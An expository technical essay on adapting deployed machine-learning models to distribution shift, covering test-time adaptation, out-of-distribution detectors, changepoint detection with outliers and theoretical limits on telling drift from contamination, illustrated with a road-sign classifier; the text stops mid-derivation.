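# Adapting a Model to a Changing World Without Learning from Anomalies

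## The problem and the simplest answer to it

A machine-learning model with fixed parameters may do worse each year at a task it once did well, because the world keeps changing after training ends. Cameras age, for example, and legislators write new rules. Continual adaptation addresses this by repeatedly updating the deployed model with the data it receives in use. But the model then also learns from faulty sensors, objects unrelated to its task, and data that someone planted to damage it. Such a system therefore needs an update filter, a rule that determines whether, and how strongly, an input may change the model.

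Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) described both halves of the problem in one paragraph of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wrote that models will need to "adapt to an evolving world" and improve from new experience, because nobody can anticipate everything during training. They also called for work to defend adaptive systems against poisoned data in deployment, meaning data chosen to make a model worse once it learns from them. Elsewhere, they asked for anomaly detectors that warn human operators without too many false alarms, and for ways to tell a "negligible nuisance" from a potential hazard. They treated adaptation and detection as separate research directions, and combining the two is harder than it looks.

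### One classifier, four situations

A car might have a classifier that sorts camera images of road signs into fifty classes. Its makers trained it on pictures taken in fair weather. Four things then happen to it.

When snow half covers the signs, their appearance changes but the classes stay the same. This is a covariate shift, which *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines in the usual way as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, between training and use, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The classifier should adapt, because a stop sign under snow is still a stop sign.

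Next, the government introduces a new sign. Poland did this on 19 February 2026, according to Interia's *Nowe znaki drogowe już od 19 lutego. Wśród nich "pas wielofunkcyjny"* (2026). One of the additions, F-24, shows a hand with a no-entry symbol and warns drivers that they are going the wrong way. According to Ciepielewski's *Nowe znaki na polskich drogach. Zmiany weszły w życie* (2026), the road authority had put up such boards before they had a legal basis, and older signs remain valid for up to ten years, so old and new signs will stand side by side for a long time. An F-24 board is an unknown-class input to a classifier from 2025 because it belongs to none of the fifty classes. This is also called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a driving system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it with one that has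 to recognise familiar categories at night. The classifier should learn the new sign, but it has no output for it, and somebody must supply a label.

Then the camera breaks and delivers frames of grey noise. The classifier should ignore them because they contain no information about road signs. But the boundary between changes to adapt to and anomalies to ignore is not sharp. Xiao and Snoek list noisy sensor recordings alongside changes in the weather as typical mismatches between training and use. If the lens is only scratched and the signs remain legible, the classifier should adapt, as it should to snow.

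Finally, an attacker sticks patches on a sign so that the classifier misreads it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing attacks always worked against certain functions of commercial car systems, but that their success rate over all systems was much lower than academic tests had led people to expect. The altered sign causes one wrong answer in a fixed classifier, but a classifier that keeps learning may also update on that answer, so it has to avoid both misreading the sign and learning from the mistake.

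For the purpose of learning, an anomaly is an input that does not come from the process the model should learn, whatever its cause. The noise frames and the altered sign are therefore anomalies, but the new official sign is not, however odd it looks.

| Input | Unfamiliar? | Useless? | Harmful to learn from? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sign in snow | Yes, by degrees | No | Not if the predicted class is right | Adapt |
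| New official sign | Usually | No, given a label | Yes, if the update forces it into an old class | Learn with a label |
| Frame from a broken camera | Usually | Yes | Depends on the update rule | Ignore |
| Sign altered by an attacker | Often only slightly | Yes, without a correct label | Yes, by design | Resist |
| One more clean stop sign | No | Nearly | No | None needed |

"Unfamiliar", "useless" and "harmful" thus name three properties that don't always occur together. A program can estimate how unfamiliar an input is when it arrives by comparing it with the training data. Usefulness depends on what the classifier will face later, which can't be determined from a single image. Harm depends on the update rule as well as the input, since a noise frame may damage a model that takes a training step on it but has no effect on one that skips it.

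Even an ordinary-looking sign can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point to stop signs that a driver should disregard, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer. The standard categories do not help much either. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, counts adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) as covariate shift, along with changes of style, so the attacker's sign falls into the same category as the snow.

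### How a model adapts without labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is continual adaptation that uses only the unlabelled inputs on which the model has to make predictions anyway. Nobody tells the road-sign classifier what the snowy signs were. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, found a substitute for labels in the model's own confidence, which they measured by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i$$

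Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class. With fifty classes, its maximum is about 3.9, reached when each class has a probability of 2%. On artificially corrupted photographs, Wang and colleagues observed that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that entropy was higher when the corruption was heavier. So they adjusted the model to lower the entropy of its predictions.

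The adjustment takes place in the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel (one of the many feature maps that the network computes from an image), subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies the result by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$. An ordinary network keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training data. Snow makes the images paler, the channel values move, and the stored numbers no longer fit. Tent throws them away and, for every incoming batch of images, does the following:

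1. It computes a fresh $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch, layer by layer, as the images pass through the network.
2. It outputs its predictions for the batch.
3. It computes the gradient of the entropy of those predictions with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and moves both a small step in the direction that lowers entropy. The new values take effect with the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and everything else stays fixed. In experiments, changing all the parameters never did better than leaving the model unadapted. Using a batch of images also matters, because with a single image the optimiser could bring entropy to zero by assigning all the probability to the most likely class, whatever the image showed. That shortcut is harder when the same parameters have to work for many images at once.

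Harder, but the pull is still there, and a little calculus shows it. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the raw number that the network outputs before converting its outputs into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H),$$

which is never positive for the leading class. For any one image, then, lowering entropy means strengthening the class that is already ahead. If that class is right, as it usually is for a moderately snowy sign, the model improves. If it is wrong, the error hardens.

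On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, the unadapted model misclassified 40.8% of images at the highest severity. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone cut the error to 17.3%, and the full method, Tent, cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the new statistics. On the larger ImageNet-C, Tent reached 44.0% error, against 49.9% for new statistics alone. Wang and colleagues also reported failures. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also brought no improvement on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original collection procedure, which introduced a natural shift of unknown kind.

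All of these tests used images from classes that the model knew, but the procedure doesn't check for this. Given an F-24 board, the gradient step pushes the model towards whichever old sign the board most resembles. A broken camera can do harm even without a gradient step. Suppose a quarter of the frames in a batch are noise and produce 0 in a channel where proper frames average 1. The batch mean drops to 0.75, so the network standardises the good frames with the wrong mean.

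### How a detector scores an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the natural candidate for keeping such inputs out of the update. A detector scores how unlike the training data an input is and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Many detectors need only the classifier's outputs. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ on input $x$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{f_i(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. Three common scores follow.

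The oldest in this line is the maximum probability, $\max_i p_i$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Entropy, by the formula above, serves the same purpose with the sign reversed, since a high value is suspicious. The third score is the energy, due to Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

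$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature, equal to 1 in the simplest case, and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. Unlike the other two, energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which often carries information about familiarity. For example, one image might produce the logits 10, 5 and 0, and another the logits 5, 0 and −5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.041, but their energies are −10.007 and −5.007. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

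None of these scores means much as an absolute number. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen digit. Detection still worked fairly well because real digits tended to score even higher, so researchers usually grade detectors by how well they rank inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random input from an unknown class as stranger than a random input from a known class. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUROC in the noise experiment was 90%.

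An update filter needs a threshold as well as a ranking, because it has to accept or reject each input. Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept a high fraction of known data. In their experiments with a CIFAR-10 classifier, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 51% of the unknown ones when the score was maximum probability, and 33% when it was energy, averaged over six collections of unknown images. The corresponding AUROCs were 90.9% and 91.9%. A detector with an AUROC above 90% can therefore still accept a third of the inputs it should reject, and that fraction matters more than the AUROC for a model that learns from every input it accepts.

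The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose ten images in a thousand are unknown and the filter performs as Liu and colleagues measured for the energy score. It would reject six or seven of the ten, along with about fifty of the 990 known images, so nearly nine in ten rejected images would belong to known classes.

Better tuning would shift these figures, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores of this kind have a deeper fault. They measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. An ambiguous picture of a known class can therefore be flagged as unfamiliar, and an unknown object can pass as familiar if it shares the features that separate the known classes. Detectors that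 measure distance in the network's internal features do no better when training gave the network no reason to learn the features needed to tell the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise a further objection that applies directly to the road-sign case. They note that some unfamiliar data should be discarded while other data are an opportunity to learn, and that a single score does not separate the two. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they found that several detectors separated each kind of unfamiliar image from ordinary ones quite well, yet gave the different kinds heavily overlapping scores. They also proved that wherever different inputs share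 the same score, moving probability among those inputs can produce new distributions that differ from the known data and from each other but have exactly the same distribution of scores. The theorem shows that no single score can exclude every case of this kind, though it does not establish that snow and sabotage are such a case.

### The simple proposal and its three premises

Put the two components together and a proposal suggests itself: learn from what the detector accepts, and ignore the rest. In symbols, with $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters at step $t$, $\eta$ for the step size, $L$ for the adaptation loss (entropy, in Tent's case), $s$ for a score that is higher for more familiar inputs and $\tau$ for the threshold,

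$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_t;\theta_t) \ge \tau\,] \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t).$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the detector accepts the input and 0 otherwise. Existing methods come close to this rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the model only on inputs whose entropy is below a fixed threshold. Li and Shelhamer (2026) explain in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy ...* that SoTTA stores only high-confidence inputs in the memory from which it adapts. They study open-set TTA, which is test-time adaptation on a stream that mixes shifted inputs from known classes with inputs from unknown classes.

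The proposal rests on three premises:

1. Inputs worth learning from look familiar.
2. Harmful inputs look unfamiliar.
3. The detector stays reliable while the model changes.

There is a decent argument for preferring familiar inputs, because without labels the model learns from its own guesses, and Wang and colleagues found that confident guesses were right more often. But they also found that corruption raises entropy, so a strict filter discards the snowiest pictures, which are the most useful ones for learning about snow. The pictures it accepts change the model little, because by the derivative above, with two classes, a prediction at 99% confidence produces a gradient on its logit about a fifth as large as a prediction at 80% does. Filtering could still work if the threshold is loose and the change is gradual. The model would adapt to light snow, heavier snow would then score as less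 strange, and so on through the winter. This doesn't help with the new official sign. A better detector excludes F-24 boards more reliably, and if one gets through, the update can only fit it to the old classes.

Among harmful inputs, the broken camera fits the premise fairly well, but the attacker does not. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer is also aiming for a score on the accepted side of the threshold. In experiments by Jaziri and colleagues, photographs with a small adversarial perturbation scored closer to the ordinary data than harmless pictures of butterflies, so a filter that rejects the strangest inputs first would have rejected the butterflies before the perturbed photographs.

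Adaptation can make the detector less reliable because its score $s$ depends on $\theta_t$, the parameters that the update changes. Tent lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, but a detector based on entropy or maximum probability needs that entropy to stay high on unknown inputs. Li and Shelhamer ran Tent on an even mixture of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 81.7% to 85.3%, while the AUROC for telling the two apart fell from 77.9% to 70.0%. Computing the score with a frozen copy of the original model would stop that drift, but snowy images would still score as unfamiliar even after the classifier had learned to read signs through snow.

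## Telling a passing anomaly from a lasting change

The assumption that inputs worth learning from look familiar is least reliable just after the world has changed. Suppose a car gets a new camera that produces much brighter pictures. The first bright frame is the strangest input its road-sign classifier has received in months, and also the most useful, because every later frame will resemble it. Low sun shining into the old camera could have produced an identical frame, and in that case the classifier should not learn from it. A detector that scores frames one at a time must give both the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the frame, such as how long the brightness lasts, how often each kind of event occurs, or a record of the camera being replaced. Faber (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Anomaly Detection in Challenging Scenarios and its Application in Cybersecurity*,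 identifies two challenges for anomaly detectors that keep learning: in many applications they receive no signal that conditions have changed, and their training data often contain anomalies.

### How long an outlier remains the better bet

Bayes' rule shows how much persistence and prior odds are worth. Suppose the car records the brightness of its frames once a minute. At any reading, an isolated outlier occurs with probability 0.01 and a lasting change begins with probability 0.001. Suppose also that both explain an odd value equally well, so that the value itself favours neither. After one odd reading, the odds are simply the prior odds:

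$$\frac{P(\text{outlier})}{P(\text{change})} = \frac{0.01}{0.001} = 10.$$

Then a second odd reading arrives. Isolated outliers can explain the pair only as two separate accidents, while a single change explains both readings:

$$\frac{P(\text{two outliers})}{P(\text{change})} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.001} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

(The formula leaves out mixed explanations, such as an outlier followed by a change, each of which is at least ten times less likely than the two it includes.) The system should therefore ignore the first odd reading and learn from the second, even if the two are identical. One more minute of data changed the odds by a factor of 100, which studying the first reading more closely could not have done, since it would have left the odds unchanged.

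In practice, the values carry some information. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of one unit, and outliers and new brightness levels can fall anywhere in a range of 100 units. If the two unusual readings are equal, the odds in favor of a change, which were 10 to 1, rise to about 280 to 1, because two unrelated outliers would rarely have the same value. If the readings are five units apart, the odds become nearly 2 to 1 in favor of outliers.

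Anomalies often come in bursts, however. A car drives through a tunnel, or a loose cable spoils every frame until the road gets smoother. Suppose that a burst begins with probability 0.01 and continues from each reading to the next with probability 0.9, which gives it an average length of ten readings. After $n$ further odd readings, the odds for a burst over a change are $10 \times 0.9^n$. They still stand at 3.5 to 1 after ten further readings, and a change becomes the likelier explanation only at the 22nd. Odds of 10 to 1 for a change take 44. In general, with prior odds $r$ and continuation probability $c$, the burst stays likelier until

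$$n > \frac{\ln r}{-\ln c}.$$

With $c = 0.99$, that means 230 further readings. A return to the old level is much more informative, because it immediately almost rules out a lasting change.

As $c$ approaches 1, the waiting time grows without limit. If a camera fails permanently, it keeps producing grey noise and the odds stay at 10 to 1. A rule that treats anything persistent as a lasting change would eventually adapt to that noise, or to altered data that an attacker kept supplying. We can't tell from persistence alone whether the model should adapt.

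### Capping what one point can cost

Statisticians meet the same problem in changepoint detection, the task of finding where the level of a series shifts. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, illustrate it with measurements from a probe that engineers lower into a borehole. The readings jump when the probe passes from one layer of rock to the next, and the engineers want to detect these jumps quickly to adjust the drill. But the probe also malfunctions for short periods and records very low values. Researchers had analysed these data many times, mostly with the outliers already removed, but engineers cannot remove outliers in advance while they are drilling.

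A common approach divides the series into segments, fits one level $\theta$ to each, and picks the division with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \left[ \min_\theta \sum_{i \in \text{segment}} \gamma(y_i;\theta) + \beta \right].$$

The loss $\gamma$ measures how badly a reading fits its segment's level, and the penalty $\beta$ discourages needless segments. With the usual squared loss, $(y-\theta)^2$, an outlier at distance $d$ from the level of a long segment adds about $d^2$ to the total that the algorithm minimizes. Giving the outlier its own segment reduces its loss to zero but adds $2\beta$, one penalty for each new boundary. When $d^2 > 2\beta$, the algorithm therefore places two false changepoints around a single bad reading.

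A loss that grows more slowly than squared error only raises the distance at which a reading gets its own segment. With absolute error, $|y-\theta|$, isolating the point lowers the total penalised loss once $d > 2\beta$. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that under any loss that grows without limit, a single reading can be extreme enough to get its own segment. They therefore recommend the biweight loss, which equals the squared error up to a distance $K$ and stays at $K^2$ beyond that, however extreme the reading.

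The cap also sets a minimum length for any change the algorithm can report. Take a segment of $\ell$ readings and merge it with its neighbour, keeping the neighbour's level. The merger saves one penalty $\beta$. At worst, all $\ell$ readings now count as outliers, which costs $\ell K^2$. The separate segment can survive only if

$$\ell > \frac{\beta}{K^2}.$$

A burst that returns to the old level needs roughly twice as much data as a lasting change to count as its own segment, because merging it with the stretches on both sides removes two penalties rather than one. This helps only after the burst ends, because until then the data don't show whether the old level will return.

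For the borehole data, Fearnhead and Rigaill set $K$ to twice the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise and $\beta$ to $70\sigma^2$, which gives a minimum length of 17.5 readings. The real delay should be slightly longer because readings at the new level still scatter around it. Each one reduces the total loss by about $3\sigma^2$ instead of the full $4\sigma^2$, so it should take about 23 readings to offset $\beta$. In their online analysis, the delay was 21 to 27 readings for every change except the last, which was less pronounced and took 40. In the batch analysis, the method detected all the obvious changes and did not mistake any cluster of outliers for a change. Doubling $K$ would cut the minimum length to 4.4 readings, but then a malfunction that repeated roughly the same value five times could be mistaken for a change in the rock.

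The method makes two kinds of error, both of which follow from the minimum length. It treats outliers as a change if they cluster around one value for long enough, and it treats real changes as outliers if they are too short. The second kind appeared in simulations. The capped loss estimated the underlying level best in almost all scenarios with heavy-tailed noise, but it did poorly on one series with nearly Gaussian noise, in which the signal kept jumping away and returning after segments barely above the minimum length. It could fit that series passably by treating every second segment as outliers. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same capped loss in another online detector, which therefore also depends on the choice of cap and penalty.

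### The price of waiting

For a model that learns, the minimum length determines when to update. Suppose the road-sign classifier adapts only after $m$ odd readings in a row. Anomalies begin ten times as often as lasting changes, and a share $c^{m-1}$ of them last long enough to trigger an update. The classifier therefore makes $10\,c^{m-1}$ false updates for every justified one. The same formula applies to an isolated outlier, with $c = 0.01$, the chance that a second outlier happens to follow.

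| Odd readings required | False updates per justified one, isolated outliers | False updates per justified one, bursts with $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 11 | practically 0 | 3.5 |
| 23 | practically 0 | 0.98 |
| 45 | practically 0 | 0.10 |

The first column also gives the delay, since the classifier classifies that many frames with outdated parameters after every real change. A designer who believes that outliers are isolated would choose two readings and expect one update in eleven to be false. If the outliers come in bursts, nine in ten will be false.

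How long to wait depends on what each mistake costs. Let $D$ be the cost of one reading's delay and $H$ the harm of one false update. The total cost per lasting change is then

$$D\,m + 10\,H\,c^{\,m-1},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$m = 1 + \frac{\ln\!\big(10\,\tfrac{H}{D}\,(-\ln c)\big)}{-\ln c}.$$

For bursts with $c = 0.9$, the best choice is 23 readings if a false update does as much harm as ten readings of delay, and 45 if it does as much harm as a hundred. Each tenfold increase in harm adds about 22 readings. When bursts are long, no value of $m$ keeps both the delay and the expected harm from false updates small, though a system can lower $H$ by making its updates easy to undo. Rules that weigh evidence more finely than a simple count, such as betting tests for shift, can use the data more efficiently, but they still need time to accumulate it.

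*METER* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) eases the conflict by separating temporary corrections from permanent changes. It detects anomalies in data streams with a base model trained on historical data. For each input, a small controller estimates whether the input departs from the patterns the base model has learned. If it does, a second network generates a correction to the base model's parameters for that input only. The base model itself changes only when a sliding window of recent data looks markedly different from the old patterns, so a single strange input does not alter it permanently. However, a long enough burst of anomalies can still fill enough of the window to cross the threshold for an update.

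### The same surprise, opposite lessons

Instead of waiting, a model can also move its estimate a fraction $\eta$, the learning rate, of the way towards each new reading. At $\eta = 0.5$, four readings after a lasting change close 94% of the gap, but a single outlier moves the estimate halfway towards it. At $\eta = 0.05$, an outlier moves the estimate only 5% of the way, but closing 90% of the gap after a lasting change takes 45 readings. A fixed rate is therefore a compromise between adapting too slowly to lasting changes and reacting too strongly to outliers. A model with information about which of the two is more likely can do better by varying the rate.

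*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) tested whether people do this. Its 39 participants played a video game in which they placed a shield on a circle to catch cannonballs from a hidden cannon at its centre. In the changepoint condition, the cannon had a 14% chance on each shot of turning to a random new direction, and otherwise kept its aim. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the cannonballs landed at random places regardless of the aim. A ball far from the shield was therefore about equally common in both conditions, but it was evidence of a new aim only in the changepoint condition.

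The ideal responses follow from averaging over the possible explanations. Let $\eta_0$ be the learning rate for an ordinary shot and $\Omega$ the probability that the latest ball came from the rare event. After a changepoint, the old estimate is worthless and the player should move all the way to the new ball. After an oddball, the player should not move at all. This gives

$$\eta_{\text{changepoint}} = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\eta_0, \qquad \eta_{\text{oddball}} = (1-\Omega)\,\eta_0.$$

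With $\eta_0 = 0.3$ and $\Omega = 0.9$, the learning rates are 0.93 and 0.03, so the same surprise should produce 31 times as much learning in the first setting as in the second.

The participants followed this pattern, though with considerable variation. In a regression on their shield movements, surprise had no consistent effect of its own (a coefficient of 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but its interaction with the condition was strong (0.71, standard error 0.07). Surprise raised learning when the cannon could turn and lowered it when balls could stray. Nassar and colleagues also recorded a brain wave called the P300, which grew after surprising balls in both conditions. A larger P300 predicted more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition. They report that an earlier brain-imaging study by d'Acremont and Bossaerts also found less learning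 from oddballs, and found no region whose activity tracked learning in both settings. The P300 thus behaves much like an OOD detector's score, in that it rises with surprise but some further process has to determine whether to learn from it.

In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with colours instead of cannonballs. People predicted the next colour in a sequence, with changepoints or oddballs occurring at a rate of 0.15. Wider pupils after a surprise went with more learning when the surprises were changepoints and less when they were oddballs. They propose that the brain switches to a new mental context after either kind of surprise. It stays there after a changepoint, but after an oddball it returns to the old context, which the odd event has not changed.

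In both experiments, however, the researchers told the participants which condition they were in. Nassar and colleagues also let theirs watch the cannon during training to prevent misunderstanding. The results therefore show that people can use knowledge of the setting, but not that they can infer the setting from a surprising event, as a deployed classifier would have to. When both kinds of surprise can occur in the same stream, the sensible learning rate depends on their relative probabilities. With the numbers from the brightness example, the learning rate for a reading that is clearly not ordinary noise should be 1/11, or 0.09, when it comes alone, and 10/11, or 0.91, once a second reading has confirmed it.

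### Flour in March 2020

All these calculations take the prior odds as given. When many governments closed restaurants, schools and workplaces within days in March 2020, the past data used by demand-forecasting models gave no basis for estimating those odds. Suppose a grocer's model predicts daily flour sales from those of earlier years, and sales suddenly triple. Some customers are stocking up and will stop when their cupboards are full. Others are baking because they are stuck at home, and will continue for as long as the restrictions last. A few are forming a habit that will outlast the pandemic. On the first day, the grocer can't tell from the sales data how much of the increase comes from each group.

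Waiting does not help much at this scale. If disruptions last 60 days on average and begin ten times as often as lasting changes, the break-even point under the formula for bursts is about 137 days. A grocer who leaves the forecast alone for four and a half months will have empty shelves for much of that time. The 60-day figure is also a guess, because a sales history with no lockdowns contains no data on how long they last.

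Outside evidence identified the cause of the rise in sales, which the sales figures could not do. Anyone who read the news knew the cause on the first day and could rule out a faulty till or a data-entry error, although the announcement did not establish how long the restrictions would really last. Faber's dissertation gives a similar role to an "external oracle", a source of correct answers such as a human analyst. The system requests feedback on some of its data and uses the answers to remove contaminated examples from the store on which it retrains.

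In this case, whether to treat the change as passing or lasting also depends on what the forecast is for. Tomorrow's flour delivery should follow the new sales figures even if sales will fall again in June. The forecast for the following March should not, or the grocer will order too much flour for a seasonal peak that never existed. The model should therefore learn from lockdown sales for the daily forecast but treat them as an anomaly for the yearly one. A temporary correction on top of a slower base model, as in METER, can accommodate both.

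Some temporary changes recur, as lockdowns did in many countries the following winter and as snow does every year. A system that keeps no record of each episode has to learn it again. Faber developed a changepoint detector called LIFEWATCH that stores descriptions of several past conditions and checks whether new data match one of them. When they do, the system can use evidence from the earlier episode to judge the change sooner, but this doesn't help with a new kind of episode, such as the first lockdown.

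### Limits that no detector can escape

The grocer's difficulty has a formal counterpart. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a preprint, proves that a drift in familiar data and a contamination by foreign data can produce exactly the same unlabelled stream. Take a detector whose scores rise with strangeness, and let $P$ be the distribution of its scores on familiar data. The operator accepts false alarms on a share $a$ of familiar inputs, so the threshold cuts off the top share $a$ of $P$. Call the distribution of scores within that top tail $Q$. Now compare two worlds:

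- In the first, the familiar data have drifted, and their scores follow the mixture $(1-\pi)P + \pi Q$. There is no contamination.
- In the second, the familiar data still follow $P$, but a share $\pi$ of the stream is contamination with scores distributed as $Q$.

A rule that sees only unlabelled scores has to choose its threshold in the same way in both worlds. Suppose that threshold catches a share $k$ of $Q$. It then also flags a share $ak$ of $P$, because $Q$ is the top $a$ of $P$. In the drifted world, the total share of false alarms is $(1-\pi)ak + \pi k$, and this must not exceed $a$. Solving for $k$ gives

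$$k \le \frac{a}{\pi + a(1-\pi)}.$$

A rule that keeps false alarms within a 10% tolerance under drift can catch at most 92% of such contamination when it makes up 1% of the stream, 69% at 5%, and 53% at 10%. Someone with labels could stay within that tolerance whether the stream had drifted or been contaminated, and catch all of the contamination.

These ceilings describe the worst case, in which contamination exactly matches the strangest familiar data and keeps arriving at a steady rate, so its persistence does not help distinguish it from drift. Balachandran notes that contamination in the usual test collections is not like this, and that a rule can do better there. Still, the theorem means that a designer cannot expect an unsupervised method to follow every drift and reject every contamination without some assumption about how the two differ.

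Even without drift, a detector cannot learn to recognise every kind of unknown input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on labelled examples of known classes, approaches the best performance available to its type of model as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration, with the same guaranteed rate of improvement.

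If every combination of known and unknown data is allowed, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial model type, because the two kinds of data can overlap. Suppose a tenth of the known images look exactly like a tenth of the unknown ones. A classifier must either accept these images and get the unknown ones wrong, or reject them and get the known ones wrong. If unknown inputs make up a share $w$ of the stream, the lowest possible error is $0.1 \times \min(w, 1-w)$. The better choice depends on which kind is more common, but training data from known classes alone contain no information about $w$.

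Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection fails if the model type has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), can reject any given input, and includes some model that accepts infinitely many inputs. A finite training set leaves most of that accepted region unexplored, and an unknown class may lie there. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7400}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so meeting it helps little in practice.

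The positive results hold only under narrower conditions. If the known data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable when a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best result both on the known data and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detectors can succeed on images that clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their framework assumes that known inputs encountered in use follow the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover how a detector should treat frames from the new camera, which show known signs in an unfamiliar way.

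Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, regard the existing theory as too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement of uniform learnability, under which one amount of training data must suffice for all the cases under consideration, to non-uniform learnability, which lets that amount vary from case to case. Under this weaker standard, several of the negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This is of limited help to the operator of a deployed system, because the amount of data required can depend on what kind of unknown input will turn up, which the operator doesn't know.

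## Filters that keep unknown inputs out of the update

No filter can recognise every unknown input, but one that catches most of the unknown inputs a system meets could still protect it. In test-time adaptation, the filter has to protect both the entropy step and the normalisation statistics.

### What one unknown sign does to the model

Take a classifier with only three classes: no entry, stop and yield. It receives an F-24 board, which belongs to none of them, and assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy of this prediction is 1.030, and the gradient formula given earlier yields

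$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_1} = -0.5\,(\ln 0.5 + 1.030) = -0.168,$$

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_2} = -0.3\,(\ln 0.3 + 1.030) = +0.052,$$

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_3} = -0.2\,(\ln 0.2 + 1.030) = +0.116.$$

A descent step of size 1 on the logits therefore adds 0.168 to the logit for "no entry" and lowers the other two. The probability of "no entry" rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and six such steps bring it to 0.92. The calculation uses only the three probabilities, regardless of what the board really is. A snow-covered no-entry sign with the same probabilities would produce the same step, which would be correct in that case.

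Tent changes the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers rather than the logits, and its steps are much smaller. But those parameters act on every image, so a change that strengthens "no entry" for the board tends to strengthen it for other images with similar features. The board's entropy also drops from 1.030 to 0.978, so an entropy-based detector will score the next board as slightly more familiar.

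An unknown object does the most damage through this step when the model is moderately confident in its prediction, so the strangest inputs are not necessarily the most harmful. If the model spreads its probability evenly, $\ln p_k$ equals $-H$ for every class and the gradient vanishes. With two classes, the gradient is largest at a confidence of about 82%.

The normalisation statistics suffer even without a gradient step, as in the earlier case of the broken camera. Suppose that in one channel the known images of a batch have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $\pi$ of the batch consists of unknown images with the same spread but a mean $\delta\sigma$ higher. The network then standardises all images with

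$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = \mu + \pi\delta\sigma, \qquad \sigma_{\text{batch}} = \sigma\sqrt{1 + \pi(1-\pi)\delta^2}.$$

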